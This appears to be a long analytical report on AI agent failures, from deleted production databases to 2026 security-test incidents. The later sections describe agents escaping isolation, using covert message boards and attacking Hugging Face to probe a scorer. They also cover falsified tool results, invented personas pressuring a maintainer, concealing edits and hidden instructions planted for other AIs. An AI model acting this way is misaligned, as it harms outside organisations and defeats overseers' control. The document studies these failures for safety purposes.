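All of these counts include only failures that somebody noticed, blamed on an agent and made public. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 incidents from two public databases for *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, and warned that their figures describe what people reported, not how common each failure is. They also checked a random sample of 280 entries that their search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents in the two databases.

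Accidents and attacks probably differ in how often they become public, because people usually notice a deleted database but may never notice a stolen password. In the file study by Zhong and colleagues, victims noticed the damage immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known. In most of the 8% where they never noticed, security researchers had found that an agent could leak credentials silently. Public reports may therefore overstate the share of harm that is accidental. But few people will publicly report losing an afternoon's work to an agent, so the total number of accidents is almost certainly far higher than any catalog shows.

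People can also blame an agent for something it may not have done. On October 14, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarized a story in the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet about the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Unnamed sources said a production company had let an AI agent into a server, where it deleted a whole finished season a month before the premiere. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown and said it knew nothing about an AI agent. The same day, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) described the claim as disputed.

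TV4 then investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the show by mistake and a backup had failed. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported on October 19 that no AI had been involved. The raw footage survived, but editors had to re-edit the season, and the launch moved to 2027. TV4 ran the investigation itself, but its finding is still better evidence than the anonymous claim.

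The case was one of two in ROGUE-AI's original 253 that conflicted with their sources, and Wang and colleagues removed it. Of the 199 incidents they kept, 29 rest on news reports alone, so a few similar mistakes could remain. Accidents missing from the catalog are harder to find. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3.5 Flash left the harm out of its final message or denied it in 77 of 136 harmful runs. A user who believed such a message might blame a colleague or a faulty disk, and the accident would never be recorded as an agent failure.

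## Whether AI agent mistakes get repaired as software bugs do

Within about a week of the PocketOS deletion, the company that hosted the database changed its systems so that the same command could no longer destroy data immediately. This was much like an ordinary bug fix, but it did not change the model that deleted the database, and that model could still make a similar mistake elsewhere.

Repairing software bugs depends on stable use, visible failures, traceable causes and lasting fixes. AI agents meet some of these conditions much better than they meet others.

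### Stable use

Hoare thought software became reliable partly because people use even general-purpose programs in much the same ways. Use of an agent varies more, because it takes requests in ordinary language and carries them out among each customer's own files, accounts and tools. A month without accidents at one company is therefore weak evidence about the next company.

Engineers define reliability as the chance of running for a given time without failure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this definition does not yet fit agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what mix of tasks to expect or what the operating conditions are. The definition comes closer to fitting an agent with a narrow job, such as handling airline refunds, than one that can run any command on a computer.

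The models also change quickly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published in November, tested 18 models, all released since July 21. Before the tests began, Google had started sending requests for an older model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to its successor. Researchers have paid little attention to how such changes affect an agent's record. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers relevant to testing agents and found only 14 that mainly concerned whether a system keeps working properly over time.

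By an old engineering rule of thumb, 100,000 hours of testing is enough for software to reach 100,000 hours between failures, provided that developers fix what goes wrong and the next version keeps the fixes. Popular agents get enough use, since an agent accumulates 100,000 hours a day if 100,000 people each run it for an hour. A new version of an ordinary program contains most of the old code, but a new model may handle the same task quite differently, so earlier fixes may not carry over.

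Customers also change the system when they give an agent wider access. An agent that has only edited files in a test folder, even for 1,000 hours, has no track record with a live database.

### Visible failures

According to *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026), software usually fails by freezing, crashing or getting stuck, but AI agents increasingly fail by continuing to act in ways the user does not want. A crash is easier to repair because it is hard to miss and stops the program from doing more harm.

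An ordinary script would probably have stopped with an error message when it encountered PocketOS's mismatched credential. The agent looked for another credential and found one that worked. The same persistence makes agents useful. When Rabanser and colleagues made agents' tools fail at random 20% of the time, most models coped well. The ability to work around a broken tool may also help an agent get around a missing permission.

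Ordinary software can also keep running while it fails, as the Patriot's did when it lost precision. But an agent can more easily make a failure look like success. Raghavan and Schneier imagine an AI agent that clears a backlog of insurance claims by denying them all. Anyone who checked only the number of open claims would think it had done the job. Raghavan and Schneier propose measuring an agent's "genie coefficient", which is how far its actions depart from what the person meant.

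Agents could make failures easier to find by reporting when they are unsure. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, meaning that tasks they rated at, say, 80% confidence succeeded closer to 80% of the time. But good calibration doesn't always help a user decide which results to check. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it gives its failures the same rating as its successes. Recent models' ratings had become better at separating successes from failures in customer service tasks, but not noticeably in general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

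### Traceable causes

A conventional bug is in particular lines of code and usually causes the same failure whenever the program gets the same input in the same state. The timing error behind Amazon's outage was harder to reproduce than most bugs, but engineers could still identify the faulty check. An agent's mistake has no such location because it depends on everything the model learned in training and all the text it has read during the task. A slightly different request or an extra tool output may therefore lead to a different action.

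The same request can produce different results. Models often generate text partly at random, and turning this randomness off does not remove all the variation, because tiny differences in how servers do arithmetic can change the output.

Intermittent mistakes take a lot of testing to repair. If an agent makes a mistake in one run out of 50, a developer needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After a repair, the developer needs about 150 more runs without the mistake to be reasonably sure that it has become rarer. For a bug that repeats exactly, one run before the fix and one after are enough.

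It may also be unclear who should look for the cause. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on a Google forum, Saw_Moe complained that Anthropic's model had deleted a project while running in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The reply contained an apology and a request for a bug report about Antigravity.

#### Measuring consistency

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times to see how much the results varied. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is

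(2p − 1)²,

and its overall consistency is the average across tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed in 60% of their runs. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the others, so its consistency is 1. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task, so its consistency is only 0.04. A developer can debug the consistent agent's failures or keep it away from the tasks it fails, but the other agent might fail on anything.

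The study covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They attempted 165 general assistant tasks, which involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer service tasks. Reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the general tasks. The 12 measures fall into four groups:

| Group | What the measures cover | Change in newer models |
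|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs have similar results, steps and costs | Little improvement |
| Robustness (3) | Whether the agent copes with broken tools, changed data formats and reworded requests | Already high for broken tools and changed formats; modest gains for reworded requests |
| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Better calibration; mixed results at identifying failures |
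| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks rules, and how seriously | Far fewer violations |

Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they know more ways to approach a task. In the customer service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations.

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. Their safety score can also hide them, because it multiplies how often an agent breaks rules by the average severity of the violations, and counts a severe violation as only four times as bad as a minor one. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets the same score as one that commits a severe violation in 1%.

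These results may not apply to today's best agents. The study used one simple agent design for each set of tasks instead of products such as Claude Code. The newest models it tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since been replaced.

Kelly and colleagues tested much newer models, though on single questions rather than agent tasks. Their 544 questions are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to calculate how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

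The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the 16-answer test. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the 16-answer test. If its errors had been random, it would have gotten all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. Most of its errors were repeated failures on the same few questions, and giving it four tries at each question raised its score only to 97.9%. Such mistakes are easy to reproduce, much like ordinary bugs. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

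Repeatable mistakes can still be hard to define. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. A developer who trained the model on the failed variant could not assume that this fixed the underlying weakness. However, models from different companies often failed on the same variant, so some of these weaknesses are probably common to the industry.

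Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, which matters less for an agent that works mainly with files and code. But an agent's task can take hundreds of steps, and one elementary mistake may spoil the steps that follow.

### Repairs inside and around the model

Retraining changes parameters that the model uses for everything it does. It can make a type of mistake rarer in thousands of situations, including ones nobody has reported, which is more than most bug fixes achieve. But it can also worsen behavior that was fine before, and developers cannot inspect the change as they would a few lines of code, so they have to test for side effects.

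Safety measures can also have side effects. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer harmless questions 1.6% of the time, which lowered its score on the 16-answer test from 67% to 63%. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an accident that happened after Anthropic's safety system automatically switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The switch may have contributed to the deletion.

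A written rule is easier to change than a model, but it works only if the agent follows it. PocketOS's agent had instructions not to take destructive or irreversible actions without permission.

Repairs made outside the model are the most like ordinary bug fixes. For example, a developer can test a block on deletions by sending the forbidden command without using an AI model, and the block will keep working after the company changes models.

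| Repair | Does it carry over to a new model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Not automatically | May change other behavior |
| A written rule | Only if the new model follows it | The agent may ignore or lose it |
| Separate credentials for live systems | Yes | The agent may find another credential |
| Confirmation that software enforces | Yes | People may approve without reading |
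| Delayed deletion and separate backups | Yes | Does not undo leaks or payments |

### The PocketOS deletion

Several companies could have prevented the database deletion on April 24. Anthropic made the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and another company made Cursor, the coding agent that used it. Railway hosted the database, and PocketOS had a powerful token in a file the agent could read. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

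In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, an account attributed to PocketOS's founder, the agent says it guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. That guess may not be the real cause, since models can give plausible but false explanations of what they did.

Railway already had a protection that would have helped. When a customer deleted a storage volume on its website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing the data, using scheduling software that Abdelwahab describes. But when the command came through Railway's API, its interface for programs, Railway erased the data immediately.

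A Railway customer had lost a volume through the API on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS did. It is unclear whether an agent sent the deletion command. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the documentation warned of permanent deletion. Railway treated this earlier loss as documented behavior but changed the API after PocketOS's loss became news, so publicity may have mattered as much as the failure itself.

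By May 1, deletions through Railway's API also had a 48-hour delay, a change the company attributed to the agent's deletion of a live database (Railway, 2026). Railway recovered PocketOS's data, Tom's Hardware reported. According to daily.dev, the company also delayed the deletion of backups, started making it easier to limit what a token can do, and offered agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens.

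Railway fixed this quickly, in the way software bugs are usually fixed. The deletion delay protects its customers against any agent, faulty script or careless person. It has also caused minor problems. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer called meirelon saw that deleted volumes were still listed, assumed the deletion had failed and kept repeating it. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, another customer could not restart a service because the deleted volume still counted toward a storage limit.

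Part of the hazard remained. Customers in the thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started by sungkhum, still wanted keys with narrower permissions. In September, Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) announced that every customer could now run coding agents on isolated machines and save checkpoints of their files. But customers can connect these machines to their existing databases, which an agent could again damage.

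There is little sign that Railway's fix spread. The data company Snowflake also began saving snapshots before it deletes storage volumes, according to its *Snowpark Container Services job service*. But it did not present this as a response to agents, and may have just adopted a standard precaution.

A fix in the agent itself could protect customers of every hosting company. In October 2025, Anthropic released a sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code, that limits which parts of a computer the agent can reach. According to *Claude Code's File-Deletion Track Record Spurs Community Safety Guide*, the sandbox was still optional after the PocketOS deletion.

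### The 48,000 deleted files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered the story on September 25. The story relies on that one post, which has since been removed.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer was repairing software that analyzed past stock-option data, and had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project, which contained 614 Windows folders that were links to the live files. While cleaning up, the agent followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 should have been deleted. It also destroyed the history that Git, the project's version control system, needed to restore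 them.

This failure was visible because the agent immediately told the developer to stop and read its message, and admitted it had broken something. The cause was also traceable. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the failure to the agent's own cleanup script, which did not recognize some Windows links.

The agent wrote this script for a single job, so correcting it would protect nobody else, and an agent could make the same error in another script. If the script had been part of a widely used program, a developer could have corrected it once and sent everyone the fix. InternetUA reports that Reddit users advised keeping copies on a remote service, but it does not mention any repair by Anthropic.

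Railway's 48-hour delay would not have helped, because the files were on the developer's own computer. But if the PocketOS agent's explanation is right, in both accidents the agent set out to delete something from a test environment and destroyed live data. The Replit agent used the same database for testing and live data. OpenAI's Codex may have had a similar problem. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports that it deleted about 240 GB on a computer where several personal folders had been moved to another drive.

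A sandbox that stops an agent from deleting anything outside the test folder, even through a link, would prevent many of these accidents regardless of which model wrote the script. It would have to be on by default to protect people who do not know that their folders contain links.

### Newer models and familiar mistakes

Newer models have stopped making many of the mistakes that older ones made. They broke fewer rules in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues found some accidents that only older or weaker models repeated. The improvement can be fast. On the 16-answer test by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 83% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92%.

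The best new models now correctly answer nearly all of a set of known problem questions. Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least one older model got wrong in four tries, so part of this success may come from how the questions were chosen. An older model that failed once by chance might also have done better on another try.

Users keep reporting similar accidents with different products. Gizmochina (2026) reported in February that a cleanup script written by Codex had wiped a developer's drive because it mishandled quotation marks. The CyberSec Guru describes a quoting error by Claude Code, running Claude Fable 5, that turned a cache-clearing command into a much wider deletion at an Indian heritage project. In March, a month before the PocketOS deletion, NewMaxx (2026) shared *Claude Code deletes developers’ production setup, including its database and snapshots*, a report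 that the agent had destroyed two and a half years of records.

Newer models still make such mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the model mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a user says that Google's Antigravity aimed a command meant for one project folder at the whole main drive.

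Most of these reports come from single users, and none shows how many similar tasks agents completed safely, so the accident rate may still be falling.

The reports show that mistakes can return after one company has dealt with them. Retraining a model makes a mistake less likely but seldom rules it out, and it does not change other companies' models. Protections outside the model can rule out a particular kind of harm, but only where someone has installed them. Railway could protect all its customers by changing one command. On people's own computers, the maker of the coding agent or the operating system would have to provide the protection, and users would have to leave it on.

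## When AI agents search for loopholes and attackers exploit careless agents

An accident can test a barrier as hard as an attack can. Nobody wanted PocketOS's database deleted, but it was safe only as long as nobody looked for the right token, and an agent went looking for one when it was blocked. The distinction between accidents and attacks is also unclear when an attacker deliberately sets up a situation in which agents tend to make mistakes.

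### How a blocked agent becomes a searcher

When a barrier stops an agent, the agent reads the error message and uses it to choose its next action. If that action also fails, the agent can use both error messages to choose another. It continues until something works, it gives up or its budget runs out.

Repeated attempts change the odds that a barrier will hold. Suppose an agent tries n different ways around it, and each has a small, independent chance p of working. The chance that at least one works is

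1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 100 attempts have about a 10% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance. The chance is also 63% if ten agents make 100 different attempts each, and if they share their discoveries, one agent's success lets the other nine follow. Agents that learn from each refusal do better than these figures, while agents that keep repeating one idea do worse.

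The agents that search longest for loopholes are usually those with no permitted way to finish their task, so a few impossible tasks can account for most attempts to get past a barrier. A barrier that has held for months may also fail as soon as a more persistent model encounters it. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that earlier OpenAI models had given up at the same obstacle that the company's agents got past in July 2026.

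The developer of an agent that searches for loopholes has more control over it than a defender has over an attacker, because the developer can retrain the agent, change its instructions and often read its reasoning. Other companies don't have this control, so if the agent gets into their systems, it is the same to them as any other break-in.

### Break-ins during security tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed that agents had acted against real organizations during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told the agents to attack other targets.

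#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, in which agents have to exploit flaws in practice programs. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but during training runs in May, some began leaving messages for one another on an internal server, and on May 26 one reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled that server's outage in early July did not know about the message board. They closed one route, removed exposed credentials and had the server rebuilt, which also erased the messages. By July 8, the day OpenAI lists the rebuild as finished, agents had internet access and a new message board.

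OpenAI's repair failed within days because its agents kept looking for a way through. CrowdStrike did not have this problem after its 2024 outage, and its repairs lasted, because its customers were not trying to crash their computers again.

Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the new board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents broke into its servers and copied a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on July 20.

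Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. Most agents had already found the right answer through a shortcut, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had found it. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

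The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but usually went ahead. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had falsified, mostly in small tests of ways to fool the scorer. Signs that agents tried to hide from people were rare and weak. There was too much text for Wijk and colleagues to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably.

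OpenAI says the break-in happened because the agents sought high scores by unintended means, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. It also blames its own missing safeguards. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of many other agents, and estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In later tests, the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

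#### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports three incidents, and a wider search later found a fourth. In all four, the model's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

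| Model | What happened | How the model treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
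| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | It explained the signs away |
| Internal research model | It broke into an unrelated company's application | It eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models. A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. In September, after more experiments, Anthropic withdrew that judgment and identified recklessness and biased reasoning as faults in the models. Biased reasoning here means that a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

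The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. The researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident on its own, and the copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labeled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. When given stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without that evidence. When a line of output showed unmistakably that the host was live, it never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

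A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more steps since reading it. A rule given at the start of a job that lasts hours may therefore have little effect by the end.

In the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so their rate on real systems may differ.

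#### The British institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately connected its agents to the internet to measure what they could do under realistic conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models in late July. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

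In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and when someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Anthropic found no concealment in its own four incidents, but the same model concealed its conduct in the British tests.

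AISI found no resulting harm to anyone, but in several cases only an alert person had prevented it. The causes it lists are the agents' persistence, a very hard task, open internet access and monitoring that was not designed to follow the tests in real time. Some instructions also contained a mistake that made the task look impossible to complete without going out of scope. This mistake cannot be the full explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

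### Human error or misaligned behavior

Many security experts blamed the testers. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, sees "preventable security mistakes" rather than "autonomous rebellion". Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in *Control. Ownership. Perspective* that all three organizations had removed normal safety features and that nobody was watching the agents as they worked. His rule is "Don't test without monitoring, and don't monitor without control". He also considered the real-world harm negligible, and arguably zero. This was fair for the British case, but Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

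The Foundation for American Innovation's article also treats the Hugging Face attack as an accident, but an unavoidable one. It applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident". Perrow argued in 1984, after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that even flawless management cannot prevent every failure in a complex system. The OpenAI case partly fits this description, because training agents to cooperate, running thousands at once and including very hard tasks were all reasonable choices, and the trouble came from combining them. But calling it a normal accident excuses too much, since some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May and monitors OpenAI already used elsewhere could have raised the alarm.

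Others blame the models. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* argues that better testing will not be enough, because agents in ordinary use have internet access. It quotes Paul Christiano, who until recently led AI safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation: "Modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent." Misaligned behavior here means only that a system acts against its developer's intentions, which does not require malice or a secret plan. In Northeastern Global News' *AI has been stepping out of bounds. Should you be worried?*, Bruce Schneier, who helped devise the "genie coefficient", calls such behavior "genial genie behavior".

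Both explanations can be true, and TechSpot reports that Anthropic came to accept both. The company admitted a "failure of operational security" and said its models were not "perfectly aligned". Either proper isolation or models that stopped when their targets looked real would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents.

If the setup mistakes were the main problem, such incidents should nearly disappear once testers isolate their agents, but if the models' behavior was the main problem, similar incidents should occur wherever agents have access and face obstacles. The British tests favor the second prediction because nobody had left a connection open by mistake. Another OpenAI case that IST describes also favors it. An internal agent was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment so that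 it could publish them on GitHub instead.

The main evidence for the first prediction is how much an agent's environment matters. IST notes that every incident involved disabled safety filters, no live monitoring and some path to the internet. Even under those conditions, 112 of the 122 runs in the British tests contained no such action. Ordinary products have more protection, so break-ins are probably less frequent in normal use than in these tests. But the tests cannot show that the risk is small, because people use agents for far more tasks than any institute can test.

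### The debate over the security mindset

Long before these incidents, people disagreed about whether AI developers should think like security engineers. In *AI safety mindset* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that they should, even if nobody attacks the system. He considers advanced AI closer to a cipher, which must survive every attack an opponent can think of, than to a bridge, which only has to stay up. His reason is that a system that searches hard for a high score may find options its designers never considered, which "produces a lot of the same failure modes" as an intelligent enemy.

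His main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the researcher Marcus Hutter. AIXI acts to maximize a reward signal, which Hutter imagined its creators would use to train it. Nick Hay, one of Hutter's students, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the signal. AIXI would then be doing what its definition requires, not malfunctioning.

Something similar happened on a small scale in ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues believe that from the evening of July 9 until the attack on Hugging Face began, most of the activity on the message board was about ways to swap the practice programs for easier ones, alter records or tamper with the scoring. But the agents were much less effective than AIXI. They misunderstood the scorer and interfered with one another's work, and some damaged their own chances to help the group.

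*Security Mindset* describes how its author, while working as a security tester, reported the same kind of flaw in one organization's website every year. The organization wrote ever more complicated filters to catch the author's last attack rather than removing the flaw, so the next attack only had to look different. The author found that the lasting solution was to make a type of flaw impossible to introduce, but could do this at scale for only about 80% of the vulnerabilities in web applications.

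A list of forbidden commands may stop a careless deletion, but an agent searching for loopholes can delete the same data with a command that isn't on the list. Taking away the agent's access to live data prevents the deletion whichever command it tries, but some agents need that access to do their jobs. *Security Mindset* also defends lists of past failures, because software developers needed many examples before they understood the real fix.

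Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) rejects the comparison with computer security. Pope argues that training has no adversaries and that it strengthens only the behavior a system is actually rewarded for. He compares this to how people learn to like ice cream by eating it. If eating it stopped being rewarding, their inclination to seek it out would stop growing. Developers who don't reward a bad behavior should therefore not expect training to strengthen it, even if a theoretical maximizer like AIXI would choose it.

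OpenAI's investigation fits this mechanism. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and scoring code, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced this. Pope's argument is weakest on the developer's knowledge, because OpenAI discovered the pattern only afterward, with monitors it had improved using hindsight. Anthropic's results fit the mechanism less well. Anthropic found some biased reasoning in training, but the rate did not rise as training went on, and the company could not identify a single root cause.

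Pope's point about adversaries is also weaker now than it was in 2023, when most AI systems produced text and could do little to the computers they were trained on. In May 2026, the agents OpenAI was training were testing the limits of its servers, although no outsider was involved.

Yudkowsky and Pope agree more about the remedy than about the comparison. Yudkowsky thinks the best defense is an AI that does not want to cause harm, and that developers should never let a system run a search they would not want to succeed. He thinks AI safety differs most from computer security in this respect, since no one can redesign an attacker's aims. The drop from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's simulation suggests that developers can reduce harmful searching at its source, as Pope would expect. But a 30% rate is far too high for an agent that makes thousands of attempts, so the barriers still have to withstand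 a search.

### Attackers who exploit careless agents

Agents already act on false assumptions, use credentials they come across and accept a stranger's word as permission. An attacker can trigger one of these mistakes when it is useful, without having to invent a new kind.

Suppose one task in 10,000 contains a serious hazard, and an agent does harm in a quarter of those tasks, a rate within the range Wang and colleagues measured. The agent then causes one accident in 40,000 tasks. An attacker who can place the same hazard in a task succeeds one time in four and can try again after a failure. If a company removes hazards from its own files, it will have fewer accidents, but its agent will be just as likely to do harm when an attacker plants one. Training the agent to notice hazards, or limiting how much it can destroy, reduces both risks.

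Agents are easy to mislead partly because they receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text. Aanjhan Ranganathan, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News that the two can become "a big mishmash".

The Hugging Face attack shows that an agent may need little persuasion to act without permission. One agent stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization. The second agent had no more authority than the first, and a criminal could have posted the same message. Wijk and colleagues also describe an agent that accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, which helps defend against deliberate forgery, but at least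 one acted on a signature without checking it.

An attack on an agent may come from another agent instead of a person. During the British tests, one agent planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. The owner of such a system would face a prompt injection attack, even though the instructions came from an agent trying to finish a test.

So far, attacks of this kind have caused little known harm, even though researchers have demonstrated many. Criminals may still find it easier to deceive people.

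The number of capable attackers is likely to grow. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described attackers who used the company's AI to run a spying operation. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to match the abilities of its July agents soon, and warns that people may use such agents deliberately. An attacker could then have agents search for other companies' careless agents around the clock. Even if attackers gain this ability, they may find other targets more profitable.

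### The Morris worm

Early computer networks also had few attackers and many flaws. On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, he wanted to measure the size of the network. A bug made the program overwhelm the computers it reached, and within hours it had infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. Morris considered releasing a second worm to stop the first, but realized he had lost control.

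The worm was partly an attack and partly an accident. Morris wrote a program that entered other people's computers without permission and hid its traces, but he probably did not intend the shutdowns. A Cornell commission concluded that he had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences, which is close to Anthropic's judgment of its models. Martin calls two much larger cases from 2017, North Korea's WannaCry and Russia's NotPetya, "malicious accidents". Both were deliberate attacks, but they spread to victims their makers had no apparent reason to hit. Western governments still held both countries responsible.

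For AI agents, the most useful lesson of the 1988 Morris worm is that a lack of earlier attacks did not mean the network could withstand one. The flaws were in thousands of machines before Morris used them, and one program could exploit them everywhere. Similarly, a trick that works on a popular AI model might work at every company that uses it.

The worm is weaker evidence that attackers will follow. The internet did attract them, but the Melissa virus spread widely in 1999, more than a decade after the worm and after the network had opened to business. Cash machines eventually attracted organized crime too. People remember both examples because attackers came, so a fair test would also include technologies that looked vulnerable but never drew much crime. Nobody seems to have collected those cases.

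Criminals in 2026 already know how to sell stolen data and demand ransoms, so they could turn to agents much faster than they turned to the early internet. But they have had access to agents since at least 2025, and the known harm is still small. That is slightly reassuring, unlike the quiet before the Morris worm of 1988, because hardly anyone was trying to make money from break-ins then.

Administrators who happened to know one another's phone numbers stopped the worm, and the response team at Carnegie Mellon was formed afterward. It took until about 2005 to build a wider network of such teams, mainly because they had to learn to trust one another. The teams improved the response to break-ins, but the software they protected remained insecure.

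### Which failures belong with security

Which record is the better guide to a failure depends mainly on whether anything adapts to the repair.

| Failure | Best guide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent misunderstands a task or overlooks a hazard | Software reliability | Nothing adapts to the repair |
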